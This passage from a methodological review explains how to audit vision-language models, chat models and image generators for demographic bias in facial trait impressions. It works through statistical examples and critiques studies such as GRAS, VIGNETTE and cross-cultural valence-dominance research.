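The two gaps differ by only 0.09 points, but the model's ratings fall in a narrower range, so a quarter of a point moves a face past many more of the others. If an employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 1.25 standard deviations above the midpoint between the groups, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations puts 12.5% of group A and 8.9% of group B on the shortlist. A gap of 0.5 standard deviations puts 15.9% of group A and 6.7% of group B on it.

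The value of s has to describe differences between faces. If the auditor instead used the spread of individual people's ratings, which might be 1.75 points, people's gap would shrink to 0.09 and the model's excess would grow to 0.41, though no rating had changed. The direction of each gap also matters. If people favour group A by 0.2 and the model favours group B by 0.2, the gaps are the same size but differ by 0.4.

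With 100 faces per group, each gap has a standard error of about √(2/100) ≈ 0.14, so people's gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. The excess gap is somewhat more certain, because the model and the raters saw the same faces and an unusual face tends to affect both. If their scores correlate at 0.6 within each group, the standard error of the excess is

√(2/100 × 2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 0.13

and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.55. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the model's gap exceeds people's without being sure that people have a gap at all.

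### Comparing faces that people rate alike

Regression can show whether the model treats the groups differently when people see two faces as equally trustworthy. The auditor fits

model score = a + b × human score + c × group

where group is 1 for faces in A and 0 for faces in B. The coefficient c is the residual gap, the model's average advantage for a face in group A over a face in group B with the same human rating. In the example, with both sets of scores standardised and a correlation of 0.6, b is 0.6 and

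c = 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.38

The residual gap is larger than the excess gap of 0.3 because the model's ratings are only weakly related to people's ratings, which account for 0.12 of the model's gap.

Noise in the human ratings can produce a residual gap even if the model has added nothing. Take a model that reproduces the whole population's average opinion of every face, including a gap of 0.2. The auditor has only the average of five raters, which has a reliability of 0.56 if single-rater reliability is 0.2. The noise lowers b from 1 to 0.56, and the regression gives

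c = 0.2 − 0.56 × 0.2 ≈ 0.09

For a model like this one, the false residual gap equals people's gap multiplied by (1 − reliability). With 30 raters and a reliability of 0.88, it falls to about 0.02. It always has the same sign as people's gap, so an auditor could easily mistake it for exaggeration. Adding faces makes it look more certain without removing it. Dividing b by the reliability removes it here, because b becomes 0.56 / 0.56 = 1 and the residual gap becomes 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.

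### Race and gender together

Testing for race and gender bias separately can miss differences between combinations of the two. Suppose a model's average trustworthiness ratings are 4.4 for White men, 4.0 for White women, 4.0 for Black men and 4.4 for Black women. With equal numbers in each group, White and Black people both average 4.2, and so do men and women. Yet the model rates White women 0.4 points below White men and Black women 0.4 points above Black men. Averages for all women or all Black people would likewise understate how extreme CLIP's scores are for Black women's faces.

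The auditor can test for such a pattern by subtracting one gender gap from the other, which here gives 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. With the same faces, this difference has twice the standard error of the overall gender gap, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many faces.

Small image sets leave little data for each group once people are divided by both race and gender. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) asked five open models to guess the occupations of 420 people from FairFace, an average of 30 for each combination of seven races and two genders. The 32 possible answers included "criminal", a judgment of character rather than an occupation. The models called women homemakers or social workers more often than men, and Indian women most often of all. They chose "criminal" more often for men, but the highest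 count for any group was 8, or 5 when the models also had to give reasons. These counts are too low to show which group the models associate most with crime.

In their explanations, the models cited smiling to support stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women, so the smile can't have decided the answer. One Qwen model justified the answer "criminal" by linking a turban to criminal gangs.

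### Testing many traits at once

If an auditor tests 100 traits on a model with no gaps between groups, about five will look significant at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, so with 100 traits, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is 0.0005 or less. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real gaps.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. Suppose five traits have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one under its threshold, so the auditor reports the first three gaps. The auditor would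 report four gaps without a correction and only one with Bonferroni.

### GRAS

Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, applied the no-gap standard to 100 traits. They took the 50 most positive and 50 most negative words from a list that people had rated, leaving out traits that a photograph can show, such as "cheerful". Their benchmark, GRAS, uses 3,570 FairFace photographs to test gender, race and age, and 1,440 photographs from another collection to test skin tone.

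The five models were small and open: PaliGemma 2, LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, Phi-4 and BLIP-2. Malik and colleagues asked each model about every trait in five wordings, including "Is the person in the image trustworthy?" and "Does the person look trustworthy?", for about 2.5 million prompts per model. They recorded the probability of "yes", which varied significantly with the wording. The two quoted wordings also differ in meaning, since only the first is about character.

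The GRAS Bias Score is the number of traits on which a model's answers differ significantly between groups in at least one of the five wordings, averaged over the four attributes. Malik and colleagues treat 0 as the unbiased ideal. The models scored from 98 (LLaVA) to 100 (Phi-4).

A model without any gaps would still score above 0 because it would fail on some traits by chance. If the five wordings were independent tests, it would fail on 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of traits. The wordings are closely related, so the true figure is probably between 5% and 23%. Chance therefore can't explain scores near 100, but a large dataset can make small gaps count as much as large ones. With 1,785 faces of each gender, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations would be significant on a single wording about 85% of the time, compared with about 11% with 100 faces of each gender. Like the percentages that Gulati and colleagues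 report, the score measures how widespread the gaps are, not how large.

It also can't be used to rank the models, because LLaVA, the "least biased", scored only 0.25 points below PaliGemma, a difference of one trait-attribute combination out of 400.

### Which groups GRAS models favoured

The direction of the gaps is more informative. For each group, Malik and colleagues report the shares of positive and of negative traits on which the group's average "yes" probability exceeded the overall average. Each cell below gives the positive share, then the negative share.

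| Group | BLIP-2 | LLaVA 1.5 | PaliGemma 2 | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% / 0% | 54% / 0% | 68% / 0% | 44% / 0% | 54% / 6% |
| Men | 30% / 72% | 22% / 100% | 16% / 86% | 34% / 98% | 26% / 62% |
| Middle Eastern | 56% / 100% | 16% / 98% | 4% / 92% | 2% / 100% | 2% / 88% |
| Black | 24% / 84% | 44% / 98% | 86% / 26% | 38% / 66% | 68% / 46% |
| White | 52% / 98% | 82% / 2% | 58% / 58% | 52% / 26% | 58% / 4% |

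All five models scored men and Middle Eastern people above average on most negative traits. Results for Black people varied much more between the models. PaliGemma and Qwen scored them above average on more positive traits than they did White people, while LLaVA scored them above average on nearly every negative trait.

According to the article, a trait counts if at least one wording is above average. Men and women can't both be below their joint average, so under that rule their shares should add up to at least 100%, but for BLIP-2's positive traits they add up to 34%. Either a trait counts in the table only if all five wordings agree, which would make the finding about men stronger, or the overall average includes the skin-tone photographs.

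When a model gives a group above-average scores on most positive traits and most negative ones, the pattern suggests a tendency to answer "yes" for that group rather than an association with good or bad character. BLIP-2, for example, gave people in their forties above-average scores on 94% of positive traits and all the negative ones. Suppose a group's "yes" probability is 0.55 for "honest" and 0.45 for "dishonest", against overall averages of 0.50 and 0.40. The group is above average on both, but subtracting "dishonest" from "honest" gives 0.10 for the group and 0.10 overall, so by this measure the model rates the group as no more or less honest than average.

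This explanation doesn't fit Phi-4's answers about Middle Eastern people, whom it linked more than average to every negative trait but to only 2% of the positive ones. Malik and colleagues did not control for facial expression, so fewer smiles in the FairFace photographs of men and Middle Eastern people could account for some of the gaps.

In the skin-tone photographs, the three darkest of ten tones scored above average on at least 80% of negative traits in 14 of 15 results (three tones in each of five models). The lightest tone, however, scored above average on at most 16% of positive traits in any model, while the fourth tone did so on at least 70% in all five. Malik and colleagues had too few photographs to balance age and gender among the three lightest tones, which may partly explain the lightest tone's result.

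### VIGNETTE

Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VIGNETTE*, had models compare two people instead of judging one. For the part that concerns traits, they generated portraits of people with stated identities, such as "old man", and placed two side by side. They asked LLaVA 1.6, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2 which of the two was, for example, trustworthy, and separately which was untrustworthy. There were 30 such pairs of words. The polarity score is

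polarity = % chosen for the favourable word − % chosen for the unfavourable word

If a model picks someone as trustworthy in 60% of comparisons and as untrustworthy in 45%, the polarity is 60 − 45 = 15. The subtraction cancels any general tendency to pick that person, whereas the GRAS shares do not correct for it.

Raj and colleagues found that positive traits did not go together. The models tended to rate attractive people high on agency (traits such as confidence and ambition) but low on morality. Darker skin tended to go with lower ratings for sociability, competence and status. Some results were odd, such as trustworthiness polarities of 32 for "mafia" and −23 for "Christian".

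The scores for Christians seem to depend on very few comparisons. Every score is a multiple of 1/22, or very nearly, which is consistent with comparing Christians to each of the 11 other religious identities once for men and once for women. A polarity of −23 would then mean that the model chose Christians as "trustworthy" five fewer times than as "untrustworthy". A model that picked at random would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, more than one time in ten.

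A bigger doubt is whether the models were judging faces, because the answer options named the two identities and a model could have answered from the words alone. Raj and colleagues replaced the names with "the left person" and "the right person" in questions about whom to choose for a role. Results stayed similar for many identities but shifted a great deal or reversed for others. Some of those shifts may come from models confusing left and right.

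Raj and colleagues' comparison of real and synthetic images raises the same doubt. They asked models to choose people for cooking and programming roles, first with real photographs and then with generated ones. For GPT-5.2, 19 of the 20 selection rates matched to within 0.01 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that synthetic images are a good substitute. But different pictures should produce at least small differences, and one would expect such a close match if the model mostly ignored the pictures and answered from the labels.

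Raj and colleagues decline to set a universal threshold for bias because the meaning of a gap depends on the task. In their example, a model's preference for an adult over a teenager to give a presentation might reflect a real difference in skill. This argument is reasonable for roles, but it doesn't justify a gap in how honest a model judges two people to be from their portraits.

### Warmth and competence in descriptions

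In *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models 18,360 generated pictures of people at work and the instruction "Describe this person objectively", which does not ask about traits. Each scene appeared in versions covering six races, two genders and three clothing colours. They then used a language program to convert each description into an embedding, and compared it with embeddings of words for warmth, such as "friendly", and competence, such as "capable".

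Both sets of words are favourable, so their embeddings partly point the same way. To separate them, Choi and colleagues used

warmth score = (w − d × c) / (1 − d²)

competence score = (c − d × w) / (1 − d²)

where w and c are the description's similarities to the warmth and competence words, and d is the similarity between the two sets of words. Suppose d is 0.5 and two descriptions both have w = 0.4. If the first has c = 0.3, its warmth score is (0.4 − 0.15) / 0.75 ≈ 0.33. If the second has c = 0.2, its warmth score is (0.4 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.40. The second counts as warmer only because it resembles the competence words less.

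Women scored higher on competence in seven of the eight models and men scored higher on warmth in six, the reverse of the usual stereotype. Part of the men's advantage in warmth could come from their lower similarity to competence words. The words that Choi and colleagues associate with competence also include "beauty" and "graceful", which have little to do with ability.

The study reports t-statistics, which grow with the number of pictures. Dividing them by the square root of the number of pairs gives the size of each gap in standard deviations of the paired differences. For competence, the gender gap in Pixtral 12B had a t-statistic of 39.3 over 9,180 pairs, or about 0.41 standard deviations. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the t-statistic was 4.5, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Both gaps are highly statistically significant, but the first is nearly nine times as large. In Pixtral 12B, changing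 white clothes to blue lowered attributed competence by about 0.27 standard deviations, almost as much as the gap of 0.29 between Asian and Middle Eastern people.

The method assigns a warmth score to any text, even one that mentions only a uniform and a grey background, so it can't show whether a model made a judgment of character. An auditor applying the strictest standard would need to know that.

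### Why the studies disagree about who scores lowest

Middle Eastern people get some of the worst results of any racial group in GRAS. In the study by Choi and colleagues, they scored low on competence but among the highest on warmth. The low competence scores are compatible with GRAS, but the high warmth scores conflict with it, because most of its negative traits, such as "cruel" and "dishonest", concern a lack of warmth.

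The studies also seem to disagree about men, but the scoring method explains much of the conflict. In Choi and colleagues' study, most models' descriptions favoured men on warmth. A standard sentiment program run on the same descriptions rated women's more favourably than men's for all eight models, which agrees with GRAS.

The conflict over Middle Eastern people is harder to settle. The choice of model doesn't seem to fully explain it, since both studies tested Qwen2.5 models and got opposite results. GRAS used cropped FairFace photographs of real people and asked about named traits, while Choi and colleagues used generated scenes with clothes and tools and asked for an objective description. They generated each scene with an Asian man first, then used software to alter the picture to show the other groups. Asking one model the GRAS questions about the generated pictures, and asking it to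 describe the FairFace photographs, would show whether the pictures or the questions caused the disagreement.

The three studies can show that a model fails the no-gap standard, but not whether its gap is larger than the gap in human ratings, because none of them collected human trait ratings of the same pictures.

### Scoring the faces that generators draw

An image generator can show a gap in two ways. It may make one racial group look more dominant than others when prompts specify race, or it may draw one group more often when prompts ask for a dominant person.

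Wolfe and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo to generate 25 portraits from a prompt for White people and 25 from a prompt for Black people, then scored them with weights fitted to the One Million Impressions ratings. The White portraits scored higher on dominance (by 1.75 standard deviations), electability (1.00) and attractiveness (0.95). The differences in trustworthiness and looking smart were not significant.

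With 25 images per group, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1.1 to 2.4 for the dominance gap and 0.4 to 1.6 for the electability gap. Both gaps had p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 34 attributes.

The evidence that the scores measure dominance is weaker. Wolfe and colleagues checked them by prompting the generator for dominant people and for their opposites. The scores distinguished the two with an F1 of 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 that labelling every image "dominant" would have given. The F1 was 0.61 for electability and only 0.12 for trustworthiness, so the lack of a significant gap in trustworthiness scores does not show that the groups were portrayed as equally trustworthy. The attractiveness result is much better supported, because the scores identified attractiveness almost perfectly. The White portraits also scored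 0.98 standard deviations higher for appearing to be outdoors, which suggests that the backgrounds differed too.

### Asking generators for a trait

An early study, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), reported that prompts mentioning a trait or an occupation produced stereotyped pictures even when they named no demographic group. The stereotypes persisted despite the makers' safeguards and users' requests for counter-stereotypical pictures.

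Later studies counted which demographic groups appear in generated images. According to *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), 91% of the people that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for negative attributes were men. Older people made up 23% of faces for negative attributes and 13% for positive ones. *Draw an Ugly Person An Exploration of Generative AIs Perceptions of Ugliness* (2025) found that every image for "cruel", "selfish" and "intolerant" showed a white person, while images for the favourable opposites of such words were more racially varied. The study had only about 16 images per word, but its result runs against the expectation that generators will associate bad traits with minorities. One possible reason is that developers have made generators vary race in flattering pictures but not in insulting ones.

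Such percentages need a baseline, because generators favour some groups even when the prompt mentions no trait. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that for prompts such as "a person", Gemini 2.5 Flash Image mostly drew women and GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men. If one generator draws women for 90% of both neutral prompts and prompts for "a trustworthy person", and another goes from 30% to 50%, only the second associates women with trustworthiness, even though the first draws far more of them. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) separates baseline skew from associations with emotions by comparing images from neutral prompts with census figures, then measuring how the demographics change when the prompt names an emotion.

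Another design fixes the group in the prompt and changes only the trait. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 13,200 faces from prompts that combined a race, a gender and a word such as "trustworthy" or "unintelligent", and measured how closely the faces for favourable traits resembled those for "attractive". This can reveal a halo effect within each group, but not which group the generator would draw if the prompt didn't specify one.

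An image generator may also convey warmth through facial expression. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found that 74.5% of the women Ideogram drew in work settings were smiling, compared with 33.3% of the men. Such a difference would distort any audit that used the pictures to test a chat model.

### Newer generators

Newer image generators still over-represent some groups. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on emergency scenes that did not specify who was present. None of the seven produced an even mix of genders, ages and skin tones, and most of the people in danger and the nearest bystanders were men. The prompts named situations rather than traits, so the results don't show whom the generators would depict if asked for a trustworthy or competent person.

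*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on prompts about occupations. The share of people who looked white rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium. The study also reports that the newest version was less biased by gender on average but more sensitive to prompt wording. Across five wordings, the share of men had a standard deviation of 13.3 percentage points, compared with 9.6 in the oldest version.

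Chance could explain much of that rise, because each wording produced only 20 images per occupation. If a generator draws men half the time, chance alone makes the share of men vary by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 11 percentage points, compared with about 7 if it draws men 90% of the time. A generator that becomes more balanced will therefore look more sensitive to wording even if the wording has no effect.

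The standard that forbids trait judgments is hard to apply to an image generator, because it has to draw some face when a user asks for a trustworthy person. *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) suggests a partial solution. Its benchmark for fictional characters defines personality through posture, gaze, gesture and interaction with the scene, and avoids physical features associated with demographic groups. The paper acknowledges that linking traits to visual cues could still reinforce stereotypes. But an auditor could use the same distinction to check whether asking for a trustworthy person changes what the person is doing or their race, gender and age.

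## Testing whose culture the impressions follow

To find out whose impressions a model follows, an auditor first needs to know how much impressions differ between cultures. In studies, Chinese and Western raters largely agree about who looks friendly but agree less about who looks capable. They may also rely on different facial features even when their ratings match.

### Ratings from 11 world regions

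In *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?* (2021), Jones and colleagues repeated Oosterhof and Todorov's American study with 11,570 people in 41 countries, which they grouped into 11 regions. The photographs showed 120 young adults with neutral expressions and grey T-shirts, 15 men and 15 women from each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latin and White). Each participant rated every face twice on one of the original 13 traits. Participants worked in a language suited to their country and saw a dictionary definition of the trait, because a word's meaning can change in translation.

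Jones and colleagues set the criteria for their main test in advance. The valence-dominance model would hold in a region if trustworthiness loaded above 0.7 on the first component and below 0.5 on the second, and dominance loaded below 0.5 on the first and above 0.7 on the second. They used principal component analysis, as Oosterhof and Todorov had, and found this pattern in ten regions. Eastern Europe failed because dominance loaded at 0.60 on the first component. The Middle East passed with 0.49, so regions with fairly similar loadings can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

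Nine regions also had a third component, on which "unhappy" and "weird" tended to load highest. Oosterhof and Todorov's data contain a similar component that fell below the usual cut-off, so the third component is not clearly a cultural difference.

Another change is harder to attribute to culture. In the 2008 study, dominance had a loading of −0.24 on the first component, so dominant-looking people seemed slightly less well-meaning. In the new data, the loading was positive in all 11 regions, including the United States and Canada (0.41). The definition of dominance as "strong and important" may have contributed, because it sounds more flattering than the word alone. If an auditor asks a model about "dominance" without this definition, its answers may not be comparable with these ratings.

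### Comparing two sets of loadings

Tucker's congruence coefficient measures how similar a component is in two groups of raters. If x stands for the traits' loadings in one group and y for their loadings in the other, then

congruence = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

This is the same calculation as the cosine similarity used with CLIP, applied to loadings instead of embeddings. Suppose that in group A, the second component has loadings of 0.9 for dominance, −0.1 for trustworthiness and 0.1 for intelligence. In group B, the loadings are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Then

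Σxy = 0.72 − 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.78

Σx² = 0.83 and Σy² = 1.32

congruence = 0.78 / √(0.83 × 1.32) ≈ 0.75

Jones and colleagues call two components "equal" above 0.95, "fairly similar" from 0.85 to 0.94 and "not similar" below 0.85. The two components in the example are therefore not similar, because intelligence loads heavily in group B and hardly at all in group A. Yet group B would still pass the test for the second component because dominance loads above 0.7 and trustworthiness below 0.5.

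The first component from each region had a congruence of at least 0.95 with the 2008 original. For the second component, congruence ranged from 0.96 in Scandinavia to 0.84 in Asia, the only region below 0.85. Jones and colleagues advise caution with these figures outside Africa and South America, because the other regions did not yield two components as the original did.

The Asian raters came from China, India, Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand. Intelligence loaded on their second component at 0.42, compared with 0.13 in the original, and confidence at 0.26, compared with 0.65. But their second component was similar to the one from the United States and Canada, with a congruence of about 0.95 calculated from the published loadings. Asian raters therefore resembled present-day North Americans more than they resembled the American students of 2008, so the differences from the original are not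 a simple contrast between East and West. The two modern groups may have been similar because they rated the same faces with the same definitions.

A system can also reach a high congruence on the first component without using any information about faces. If it only distinguished favourable trait words from unfavourable ones, its loadings might be 1 for every favourable trait, −1 for every unfavourable one and 0 for dominance. Those loadings would have a congruence of 0.99 with Oosterhof and Todorov's first component.

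Congruence doesn't compare the ratings of individual faces, so two groups of raters could have identical first components even if they ranked the faces in opposite orders. For example, one group might trust smiling people and the other stern ones, while both see the people they trust as caring and responsible.

### Why another method gave a different answer

Jones and colleagues then analysed the data with exploratory factor analysis, which assumes that a few hidden factors cause the ratings and treats any variation those factors do not explain as measurement error. The version they used allows the factors to be correlated. If people who look kind also tend to look capable, factor analysis can keep the two qualities as separate but correlated factors, while principal component analysis will probably combine them in one broad "favourable" component.

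Jones and colleagues chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data. They again found two factors in the 2008 data, trustworthiness and dominance. They found more than two in all 11 regions, and no region passed the test.

The model also failed in the United States and Canada, so these results do not suggest that it holds only in the West. Nor do they show that dominance is unimportant, because the test considered only the two factors that explained the most variance, and a region where dominance came third would fail. The 2008 study used only 66 faces, which made additional factors harder to detect than with 120. The safest reading is that two dimensions are too few to describe people's impressions in any region.

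### Capability in place of dominance

Chinese raters may judge faces on a different second dimension. Wang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *A data-driven study of Chinese participants' social judgments of Chinese faces*, asked 32 Chinese people to describe photographs of 100 Chinese men and women in their own words. The researchers drew 14 traits from these descriptions, had 20 raters in China score the faces on each, and dropped two traits on which the raters agreed too little.

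The first component, which the researchers called approachability, closely resembled valence and explained about 68% of the variance for men's faces and 73% for women's. The second explained about 12%. They named it capability because intelligence loaded on it at 0.85 for men and 0.83 for women, and attractiveness at 0.69 and 0.82.

Although nobody's descriptions had produced a dominance trait, Wang, Han and colleagues also collected dominance ratings and repeated the analysis. Dominance loaded on approachability (−0.76 for men's faces and −0.90 for women's) rather than forming its own component, so these raters saw a dominant-looking person mainly as an unfriendly one.

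The choice of traits may explain part of this result. A component emerges when several traits vary together. Oosterhof and Todorov's list included aggressiveness and confidence as well as dominance, while the Chinese list had "vicious" but nothing like confidence. In Jones and colleagues' Asian data, which used the original 13 traits, dominance had the highest loading on the second component (0.86). Having Chinese and Western raters judge the same faces on both lists would show how much of the difference comes from the raters.

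Sutherland, Liu and colleagues compared the two cultures directly in *Facial first impressions across culture*. They first asked 20 people in China and 20 in Britain to describe faces of their own race. In both groups, 59% of character descriptions concerned warmth. Neither group mentioned dominance, although one Chinese participant wrote "strong".

New participants then rated 500 Asian and 500 Caucasian faces from the internet. British participants used the words most common in British descriptions, such as "friendly" and "kind". Chinese participants used the most common Chinese words, some of which have no close English equivalent. One, which the researchers translate as "wretched", describes someone unattractive in both character and appearance.

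Despite the different words, the two groups' approachability scores correlated at 0.94 for Caucasian faces and 0.93 for Asian faces. Their capability scores correlated at 0.69 for Caucasian faces. The researchers could not calculate a capability correlation for Asian faces because the British ratings of those faces did not yield a stable capability dimension.

The features that made a face look capable also depended on its race. Capable-looking Caucasian faces tended to be older and darker-skinned, while capable-looking Asian faces tended to be younger, lighter-skinned and more masculine. The Caucasian pattern was weak. When Sutherland and colleagues blended the highest-scoring Caucasian faces into one image and the lowest-scoring into another, another group of British raters did not rate the two significantly differently on capability.

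These studies suggest that an auditor will find more agreement between cultures about warmth than about competence. The studies may understate the differences between cultures, because the Chinese participants who rated the 1,000 faces had been living in Britain for about a year and a half on average.

### Age, smiles and the traits people disagree about

Song, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Do you see what I see?*, collected ratings from 428 White Americans and 23,304 people in China. They judged how other people would see 1,099 Caucasian and 1,638 Asian faces from the internet on one of 15 traits. The two groups disagreed most about who looked "responsible" and "successful", especially for Asian faces.

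Age accounts for some of this disagreement. Americans rated older people much higher on both traits, while Chinese raters slightly favoured younger people. Chinese raters gave middle-aged Asian men particularly low scores. Song and colleagues suspect that news photographs of corrupt officials have created a stereotype, but did not test this. A model that learned from American ratings to score older people as more responsible would get the direction of the age effect wrong for Chinese viewers.

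A smile also seemed to matter more to the American raters. The table gives average ratings of warmth-related traits on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Faces | Chinese raters | American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, not smiling | 4.56 | 4.34 |
| Asian, smiling | 5.52 | 6.72 |
| Caucasian, not smiling | 4.13 | 3.65 |
| Caucasian, smiling | 5.60 | 6.35 |

On a nine-point scale, Americans rated smiling people 2.4 to 2.7 points higher than unsmiling ones, while Chinese raters rated them 1.0 to 1.5 points higher. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups use the scale. The smiling and unsmiling faces also belonged to different people, who could have differed in other ways.

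Smiles also distorted the comparison between races. About 71% of the Caucasian faces were smiling, compared with 31% of the Asian faces, and the Caucasian faces received higher warmth ratings overall. When Song and colleagues compared faces with the same expression, the Asian faces scored higher on average.

Sutherland and colleagues cite earlier research in which smiling people looked more intelligent to viewers in Germany and China but less intelligent to viewers in Iran. A model that consistently rates smiling people as more intelligent would therefore match the German and Chinese viewers' impressions and contradict those of the Iranian viewers.

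### Own-race and other-race faces

People recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, and this other-race effect might extend to trait impressions. Wang, Quinn and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for an other-race effect in dominance and trustworthy judgements*, tested this with 128 East Asian and White participants. They showed 90 pairs of faces from each of three races (Asian, Black and White) and asked which face in each pair looked more dominant or more trustworthy. Their measure of agreement was

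reliability = 2 × |share choosing one face − 0.5|

which is 0 if participants split evenly and 1 if everyone chooses the same face. Participants agreed with one another about as much on other-race faces as on faces of their own race. White participants agreed more than Asian participants did on both traits, with averages of 0.31 and 0.25 for dominance and 0.37 and 0.31 for trustworthiness.

Agreement was weaker than these figures suggest. Wang, Quinn and colleagues treat 0 as the chance level, but people who guess rarely split exactly evenly, so with 30 people guessing the measure would average about 0.15. The higher chance level hardly affects the comparison between races, because the same participants judged all three sets.

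In half of the pairs, both photographs showed the same person. Participants agreed as much about which photograph looked more trustworthy or dominant in these pairs as in pairs showing two different people. Impressions therefore depend heavily on the particular photograph, so an auditor comparing cultures has to show everyone the same pictures.

In a second experiment, 40 participants rated single faces. The Asian and White participants' average ratings correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 for dominance and 0.67 to 0.75 for trustworthiness, depending on the race of the faces. Both groups rated Asian faces as less dominant than Black or White ones, so two cultures can share a difference in how they rate demographic groups. The Asian participants had again been in Britain for about a year on average, which may have brought their impressions closer to those of the White participants.

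### Similar ratings from different features

People from different cultures can also give similar ratings for different reasons. In the University of Glasgow doctoral thesis *In the face of diversity*, Gosetti (2025) used a computer model of three-dimensional faces to find which features of shape and complexion made Black African, East Asian and White European faces look trustworthy or dominant to White Western and East Asian observers.

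Western and East Asian observers gave similar ratings to faces of each ethnicity but based them partly on different features. The features specific to Western observers resembled expressions such as smiling and frowning, while those specific to East Asian observers did not. This fits Song and colleagues' study, in which smiles affected the American raters more strongly. Oosterhof and Todorov's explanation, that people mistake the structure of a resting face for a faint expression, may therefore apply better to Western observers than to East Asian ones.

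Gosetti concludes that similar ratings are not enough to show that impressions are universal. By the same reasoning, an AI model might match Chinese ratings on one set of photographs while relying on the features that Western viewers use, then fail on photographs in which those features no longer occur together. Researchers could detect this by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the model's ratings change as Chinese raters' do.

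### Chat models compared with world regions

Gürkan and colleagues asked whether chat models' impressions follow the valence-dominance model and whether they resemble those of people in particular world regions. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They used principal component analysis to compare the models' components with those from the world regions.

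The first component had a congruence of 0.97 to 0.98 with every region, but the imaginary system that uses only whether each word is favourable would score about 0.99 against Asia's first component. The match therefore shows that the models use trait words sensibly, but not that they judge faces as people in any region do.

The second component did not match any region. Its congruence ranged from 0.65 with Asia to 0.79 with Eastern Europe, below the cut-off of 0.85. These figures do not show that the models follow Western raters. Asia was the least similar region, which might suggest a Western slant, but the most similar was Eastern Europe, the one region that had failed Jones and colleagues' test.

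Gürkan and colleagues can still report that the models replicated the valence-dominance structure, because their replication test uses only the loadings of trustworthiness and dominance on the two components, while congruence uses the loadings of all the traits. Dominance can load highly on the second component even when other traits load on it quite differently from the human pattern, as with group B in the three-trait example.

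The congruence figures in the March 2025 version of the paper may contain an error. They are almost identical for all three models, even though congruence depends on the loadings and the models' loadings for trustworthiness and dominance differ. The figures are not a reliable basis for ranking the models until someone has recalculated them from the ratings.

Even correct congruence figures would not show whose culture a model follows, because congruence does not measure which faces received high ratings. To test this directly, an auditor would need to correlate the model's rating of each face with the average rating from each region. Jones and colleagues have published their raw data, so this could be done without recruiting raters.

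### Linking traits to countries

A model's outputs can also reflect stereotypes about countries, whichever culture's impressions they follow. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, tested four models that match images with text: ALIP, LaCLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2. They compared FairFace photographs with captions such as "A talented person from Kenya", using six favourable words, such as "smart" and "honest", and six unfavourable ones, such as "criminal" and "lazy". For each word, they recorded which country's caption best matched each face.

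Each race had its own list of eight to ten countries. A Black person's photograph could match Nigeria or the United States, for example, but never France. The results therefore show only which country on each list a model favors.

Madasu and colleagues conclude that the models link traits to countries in stereotyped ways. But BLIP-2's results mostly suggest that the model simply favours a country whatever the trait. For South Asian faces, it chose Bhutan for 81% of photographs when the trait was "smart", 83% for "honest", 86% for "criminal" and 99% for "lazy". A stereotype about Bhutanese people should produce different results for good and bad traits.

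The paper also reports that BLIP-2 linked all the negative traits for Black people to the Democratic Republic of Congo, but its detailed results show this for only four of the six. BLIP-2 linked the other two, "lazy" and "dangerous", to Ethiopia. The largest share for Congo, 91%, was for "hardworking". When the caption named no trait, BLIP-2 matched 80% of Black people's photographs to Congo, so the 86% for "criminal" is only a small increase.

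An auditor could separate the trait from the country by measuring a face's similarity to the caption "a criminal person from Kenya" and subtracting its similarity to "a person from Kenya". Hausladen and colleagues subtract a neutral caption in the same way.

### When raters in one country disagree

An average can misrepresent a country whose people hold several views. If half the raters give a face 8 out of 9 for trustworthiness and the other half give it 2, the average is 5. A model that answered 5 would match the average but none of the raters.

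Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, developed a method for such cases. It extends cultural consensus theory, which estimates a group's shared beliefs from its members' answers. The method assumes that each rater belongs to one of several groups and that each group has its own consensus about every face. On a suitably transformed scale,

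rating = a × (group's consensus + error) + b

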